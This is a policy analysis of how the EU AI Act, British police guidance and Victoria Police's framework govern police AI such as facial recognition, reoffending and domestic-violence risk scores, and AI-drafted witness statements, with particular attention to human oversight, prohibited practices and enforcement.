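European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes delays to the standards that the Commission requested from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on how providers manage quality.

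The others are in draft. Those on logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)) and on risk (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)) went to national members for comment in May 2026. The draft on human oversight followed in August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards institute, lists a public consultation on it that closed on 7 October. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to cover policing details such as how many matches an officer can review in an hour.

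Reading the draft from DIN cost at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in developing these standards. Openness matters more for police AI than for most products, because people stopped by the police have a stake in what counts as adequate review but are not customers.

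The deadline no longer depends on the standards, so if they are late again, providers will have to show compliance by other means. For face matching, they would then need an outside assessment instead of the self-assessment open to providers that have fully applied harmonised standards.

### Who supervises the police

Article 74 requires each member state to name a market surveillance authority to enforce the Act for police systems. This must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, so an interior ministry that runs the police could not easily qualify.

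The authority can demand documents, investigate a system that presents a risk and order its withdrawal. These powers are much broader than those of the police inspectorate in England and Wales. But each country decides how far fines apply to its public authorities, so a police force might be ordered to stop using a tool but not be fined.

When police face matching software needs an outside assessment, this same authority carries it out. If it approved the oversight features in 2027, it may be reluctant to conclude in 2029 that they never worked. Other police systems, including reoffending scores, need no outside assessment, so the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration.

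With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole authority over providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise the police who use these systems. If a force used one to profile suspects, the AI Office could investigate how the company designed it, while the national authority investigated how officers used it. Each might need evidence that the other held.

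Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77. Under the amended version, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or the police force if necessary. They keep any power they already have to ask the police directly. An equality body handling a complaint about biased face matching could use Article 77 to get the kind of test results that Edward Bridges' expert witness never saw.

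### Whether anyone can verify effective oversight

An inspector can easily check that the software has a stop button, that the manual explains the scores and that officers attended a course. None of this shows how many wrong matches the officers catch. The Act uses the word "effectively" but does not say how to measure effectiveness. A provider may also have to declare that its system complies before most of the officers who will oversee it have used it.

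Brandner and Louban argue that it is difficult to find someone who could oversee the system in the first place. They drew on interviews with investigators, data analysts and other specialists in two German research projects. Investigators often did not understand how the systems worked and depended on long exchanges with analysts, who did not always know enough about the case to judge what an output meant. For example, a detective may know that a word is local slang for a drug but not that a translation program tends to mistranslate it, while someone who understands the program may not know the slang.

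They suggest creating dedicated roles that combine both kinds of expertise, but think wider changes may be necessary. A force could also pair an investigator with an analyst, since Article 26 refers to "natural persons" in the plural. Pairing could make responsibility for digital tools less clear, and the interviews found that it was often unclear already, so the force would have to record which of the two can reject an output. The interviews are evidence of a risk, but they do not show how often poor oversight led to a wrong result.

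Ben Green's argument against relying on human reviewers applies less to the Act than to most of the policies he surveyed, because the Act also requires testing, risk management and adequate data, and treats oversight as a safeguard against the risks that remain. But the provider of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending decides for itself whether these measures are sufficient, so the evidence Green asks for may exist only in the provider's files.

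Article 14 also does little to address overseers' motives. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable motives. Article 14 covers the first two, and its provision on awareness of automation bias may help a little with the third. Whether an officer wants to find errors still depends on her police force.

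Effective oversight can be measured even though "effective" is hard to define. Article 9 already requires testing against thresholds set in advance, and a provider could set one for the officer and the software together, such as catching at least 80% of false matches. If reviewers caught 88 of 100 planted false matches, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate would be about 80% to 93%, and its low end would just meet the threshold. An authority could check the result if the test was realistic.

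A provider's test would not show how officers at a particular station perform under their own workload and superiors. Article 26 requires the force to monitor the system, so a supervisor could reasonably ask for results from tests that plant errors to see whether officers catch them. The text does not expressly require these tests, and some forces will decline to run them. Forces that do run them will find it hard to withhold the results as sensitive operational data, because a test can use volunteers' faces and no information about real suspects.

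## Police principles and the AI Act compared

Police principles in Britain, Australia and New Zealand start from a general rule that AI may inform a decision but a person must make it. The AI Act has no such general rule. Article 14 requires only that people be able to overrule a high-risk system. The system could therefore act by itself while an officer watched, unless another law required the officer to decide. Only a few provisions of the Act limit software to a supporting role, and the limit differs between them.

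### Predictions based only on a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans marketing or using AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

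In Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, "solely" refers to the information behind the prediction, whereas in the Law Enforcement Directive it refers to how much a person contributed to the decision. A tool that scores every young man in a town on his risk of offending, using only his address, debts and school record, is therefore illegal under the AI Act even if an officer spends an hour on each score. Her decisions may still escape the Directive's restriction on automated decisions because of the time she spent.

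At the other extreme, software that compares a burglary suspect's phone location with the times of five break-ins helps a detective assess facts, so the ban should not affect it.

The 200 home visits in the earlier example are harder to classify. If the software scored people from their past convictions, it used verifiable facts, but those facts concern past crimes, not what the person might do next. The exception for human assessment also refers to "involvement" in a criminal activity, which fits a past crime much better than a predicted one. Yet the Act's high-risk list includes tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, which would be pointless if the Act banned them all. Courts will have to decide which of these tools are banned, perhaps by looking at how much a score depends on proven conduct and how much on characteristics such as age or address.

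Authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found that none had announced any action.

### Arrests based only on a face match

The AI Act prohibits police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of a facial recognition system, whether they use it live (Article 5(3)) or to search stored images later (Article 26(10)). The Law Enforcement Directive lets national law authorise solely automated decisions, but these two provisions contain no such exception, so a national parliament cannot allow arrests based on a match alone.

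The Act's wording has two weaknesses. First, "adverse legal effect" is narrower than the Directive's test, which also covers decisions that significantly affect someone. An arrest clearly has a legal effect, but a few questions in the street may not, especially if the person is free to walk away. Second, a detective who adds a photo line-up to a face match is no longer relying "solely" on the match, even though the line-up largely tests the same resemblance again. The Detroit settlement requires independent evidence before an arrest. A European court might read the same requirement into the Act, although it is not in the text.

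Article 26(10) also requires police to get approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, when they search stored images for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective with a still of an unknown watch thief could therefore probably search without approval, as Detroit police did when the software matched an image to Robert Williams. The detective would still have to document the search in the police file, according to the text published by the European Commission. The article also bans untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

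### Explanations when a person made the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the police force or other deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a page from the Commission's help service, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

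Article 86 requires only that the decision be taken "on the basis of the output". The word "solely" does not appear, so a police force cannot refuse an explanation on the ground that an officer made the final decision. Suspects could therefore learn more under Article 86 than under the Directive's right of access, which does not list the logic behind a score among the information to be provided.

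EU or national law can create exceptions to the Article 86 right to an explanation, and police will want one for active investigations. People can use the right only if they know that software played a part in the decision. Article 26 requires most deployers to tell them, but for police it refers to the Directive's rules on information, which allow countries to delay or withhold notice. An explanation does not entitle the person to a new decision under Article 86.

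### Whether "support only" lowers a tool's legal duties

Suppliers have a reason to describe their products as decision support. If the description is accurate, it can matter in data protection law, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The description makes little difference to whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, address whether human involvement affects a system's classification. The law firms Addleshaw Goddard and Cuatrecasas both read the draft as saying that it does not, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. A reoffending score is therefore high-risk whether an officer approves it at once or questions it at length. This is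 sensible, since a supplier could otherwise avoid the duty to make human oversight possible just by promising that a human would be involved.

A supplier has a better chance with Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
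- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for one of the listed uses.

Human review therefore matters to one of these conditions, but only for software that looks back over decisions people have already made.

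The law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into predefined categories as an example of a procedural task, so software that sorts a case file into statements, photographs and phone records could be exempt from high-risk classification. The exemption does not cover software that sorts suspects by how dangerous they seem, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under *Article 6* (AI Act Service Desk).

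Dividing a tool into small parts should not let a supplier avoid the high-risk rules. According to Freshfields, the draft exempts only components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A transcription program built as the first stage of a risk score contributes to that score, so it would not be exempt. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

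A police force can also turn an ordinary tool into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that does this takes on the provider's duties. A force that told its officers to score suspects with a general-purpose chatbot would itself have to meet the requirements for risk management, testing and logging.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that the Commission had extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. That version could change the examples or the treatment of preparatory tasks. It is less likely to exempt systems from high-risk classification because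 a human is involved, since Annex III itself classifies systems by their intended use.

### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules in England and Wales, including data protection law, with Victoria Police's framework and the EU Act.

| | England and Wales | Victoria | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | The Covenant requires "due regard"; data protection and equality law bind | A framework that the force wrote for itself | Law, though countries decide whether to fine police |
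| Who must act | Mainly police forces | Victoria Police | Suppliers and police forces |
| Stages covered | Guidance covers all of them | Development, deployment and operation | Design to withdrawal, for high-risk systems |
| Reviewers | A human makes the final decision; no general rule requires two | A human decision-maker; no general rule requires two | At least one; two for remote biometric identification, unless the law exempts police |
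| Remedies | Complaints, court action and a right to contest some automated decisions | General complaints and court action | Complaints to the supervising authority and explanations under Article 86 |

The Covenant also applies to people who develop police AI, but a chief constable who wants test results from a supplier still needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide them. In the EU, a supplier of a high-risk system will have to test it and document the results even if the customer does not ask for this.

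### British plans for facial recognition

Ministers intend to put part of the first column into law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation, proposes a statutory framework for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs.

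The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), also published on 4 November, gives more detail. Police use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers could use facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. The government would also write a statutory code of practice.

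In a large city, officers could nearly always believe that someone on their list might be present. The condition will therefore restrict them only if the law or the code requires a specific reason for choosing a particular street. The announcement also does not require a judge's approval or a second reviewer.

The Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, was still waiting for ministers to lay the Bill before Parliament (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). As of December 2026, police therefore still use facial recognition under what the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork" of existing rules.

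Webster supports the plans but wants to know who will judge whether each technology works and is acceptable. He also asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. This matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act of Parliament.

### A live facial recognition alert

If cameras in a London shopping street match a passer-by to a man wanted for shoplifting, one engagement officer decides whether to approach the passer-by. A police officer authorises the deployment, and force policy largely determines which offences can put someone on the watchlist. No statute requires a second person to confirm the match.

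Victoria's rule would require a person to decide whether to make the stop, but it does not by itself determine which crimes justify the cameras or whether that person must look at both photographs.

In an EU country, police could not lawfully use the cameras to look for him. Article 5 bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for three purposes:

- finding missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
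- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects and offenders in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Murder is on the list of offences, unlike ordinary shoplifting, so the police could look for a murder suspect if their country had passed a law allowing it. They would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority, with limits on the time, place and people sought. In an emergency, they could start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but they would have to stop and delete the data if the court or authority refused. From December 2027, two people would also have to confirm the match separately, unless a law exempted the police.

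A recent London operation shows how much difference these limits could make. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. Stopping the other 79 would be hard to fit into any of the three purposes unless police suspected them of a listed crime or could point to a specific threat. One could argue that the seven arrests justified the stops. European legislators have largely decided in advance when such stops are justified, while in London the police mostly decide.

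The ban on live recognition is less likely to affect an officer who checks the face of someone standing in front of her. Under the Act's preamble, police can still identify people who refuse to identify themselves or cannot prove who they are during an identity check, without the prior authorisation required for street cameras. London's trial of operator-initiated recognition might therefore be allowed under the EU's rules, at least for such people.

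None of these rules specifies how many false matches reviewers must catch. The European procedure makes an unjustified search much less likely, but a judge who approves a search for a murder suspect cannot know which passer-by will look like the suspect.

### A domestic violence risk score

A woman reports that her former partner has threatened her. Software rates her risk as low, and an officer who agrees with the score gives her little protection.

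In England, the College of Policing's rule requires the officer to make the final decision. Equality law also requires the force to consider whether the tool might work less well for some women. The woman's other rights depend on how carefully the officer reviewed the case. If the officer barely looked at the score, the decision may count as solely automated, and the stricter rules on sensitive data would apply because the form probably contains health information about injuries or pregnancy. If the officer reviewed the case properly, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply, so the woman has no right under them to contest the decision, even if the score heavily influenced it.

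Under the EU AI Act, the tool is high-risk however carefully the officer reviews its scores. The supplier and the force therefore keep all their duties, and the woman can ask under Article 86 what part the score played in the decision.

Article 5(1)(d) could also apply, because a score for the woman's risk partly predicts what her former partner will do. A score based on the threats and assaults she has reported uses more than his profile. A tool that identified men as future abusers from their age, job and debts before anyone had reported anything would be illegal. A supplier should not be able to avoid the ban by calling the same score a risk to the woman instead of a risk from the man, though no court appears to have decided this.

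The man could also try to use Article 86. If police imposed restrictions on him because of the score, he might ask for the main elements of that decision, and the answer could reveal what the woman had told them in confidence. Countries will need an exception that protects her account without letting police withhold explanations from everyone.

Victoria's rule requires a human decision-maker and gives priority to human discretion. It does not specify whether officers may lower a score as well as raise it; Spanish officers using VioGén cannot lower it. None of the three sets of rules limits how many women in serious danger the tool may rate as low risk, though for those women such a limit may matter more than who makes the final decision.

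### An AI-drafted witness statement

In the earlier example of the man whose bag was stolen, the drafting software invents a brown-haired thief, and neither the man nor the officer notices before the man signs.

The College's rule does little to keep the false description out of the statement, because people make every decision. The man decided to sign, and a prosecutor will decide whether to bring a charge. The Covenant still applies to the software because it covers all police AI, but criminal justice bodies have not yet agreed how to treat the faulty draft.

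Victoria's wording fits better because it requires a human decision-maker for every process involving AI, including drafting. Someone would have to decide that the text was fit to use, but a tired officer could do so without listening to the recording again.

The drafting tool is probably not on the EU Act's high-risk list, so the supplier would not need the Article 6(3) exemption or have to document or register the tool as exempt. The man could not use Article 86, and Article 26 would not require the force to give the officer time to check the draft. The force would still have to support her understanding of AI under Article 4, and data protection law and national criminal procedure would also apply.

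The list may also give suppliers a bad incentive, because it includes tools that evaluate how reliable evidence is. Suppose a supplier wanted to add a feature that marked each sentence of the draft as well supported or doubtful. If the feature only compared the draft with the recording, it would probably not count as evaluating evidence. If it also marked places where the witness seemed to contradict himself, the whole product might become high-risk. A cautious supplier could leave the feature out, even though it might have caught the brown hair.

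### Strong duties for some tools, weaker ones for all

Supporters of the Act can point out that police forces and their suppliers cannot change it, whereas a force can change its own principles. The Act also imposes duties on the suppliers who made the early choices about a system, whom the officer who receives a face match may never meet.

The argument for police principles is that they cover tools the Act leaves out. Victoria's wording applies to an AI-drafted statement or a burglary report that software ranks 640th, and nobody has to classify the software first. The principles also apply now, and police can revise them quickly when a new kind of tool appears. Under the Act, it might take years of argument about Annex III before a court classified an AI agent that assembles case files.

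Both descriptions are right on paper, but the Act is stronger in practice where it applies, because broad principles achieve little if nobody enforces them. Avon and Somerset's data ethics group never met, and a Derbyshire detective allegedly broke the force's conditions for using Copilot. The Act could also achieve little if suppliers assess themselves generously and authorities rarely inspect them, but an outside body would at least have the power to intervene. Where AI drafts statements or ranks crime reports, the Act may offer so little that even a loosely enforced principle is worth having.

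Countries can combine the two approaches. An EU police force can apply its own principles to tools outside Annex III, and Britain could put more duties on suppliers. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the British government has proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology centrally. A single national buyer could insist on logs and independent tests that a small force might struggle to obtain, but if it chose a bad tool, every force could end up with it.

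JUSTICE (2026), in its response to the consultation on facial recognition, argues for a law based on what a tool does rather than its underlying technology. The law would cover policing tools that identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about or profile people. The facial recognition alert and the domestic violence score clearly fit. The drafting software might not, since its purpose is to write down what a witness said, even if it invents a description. Adding "generate" to the list would bring it within the law. California's approach is simpler because it regulates the police report itself, so nobody has to decide how risky the software is.
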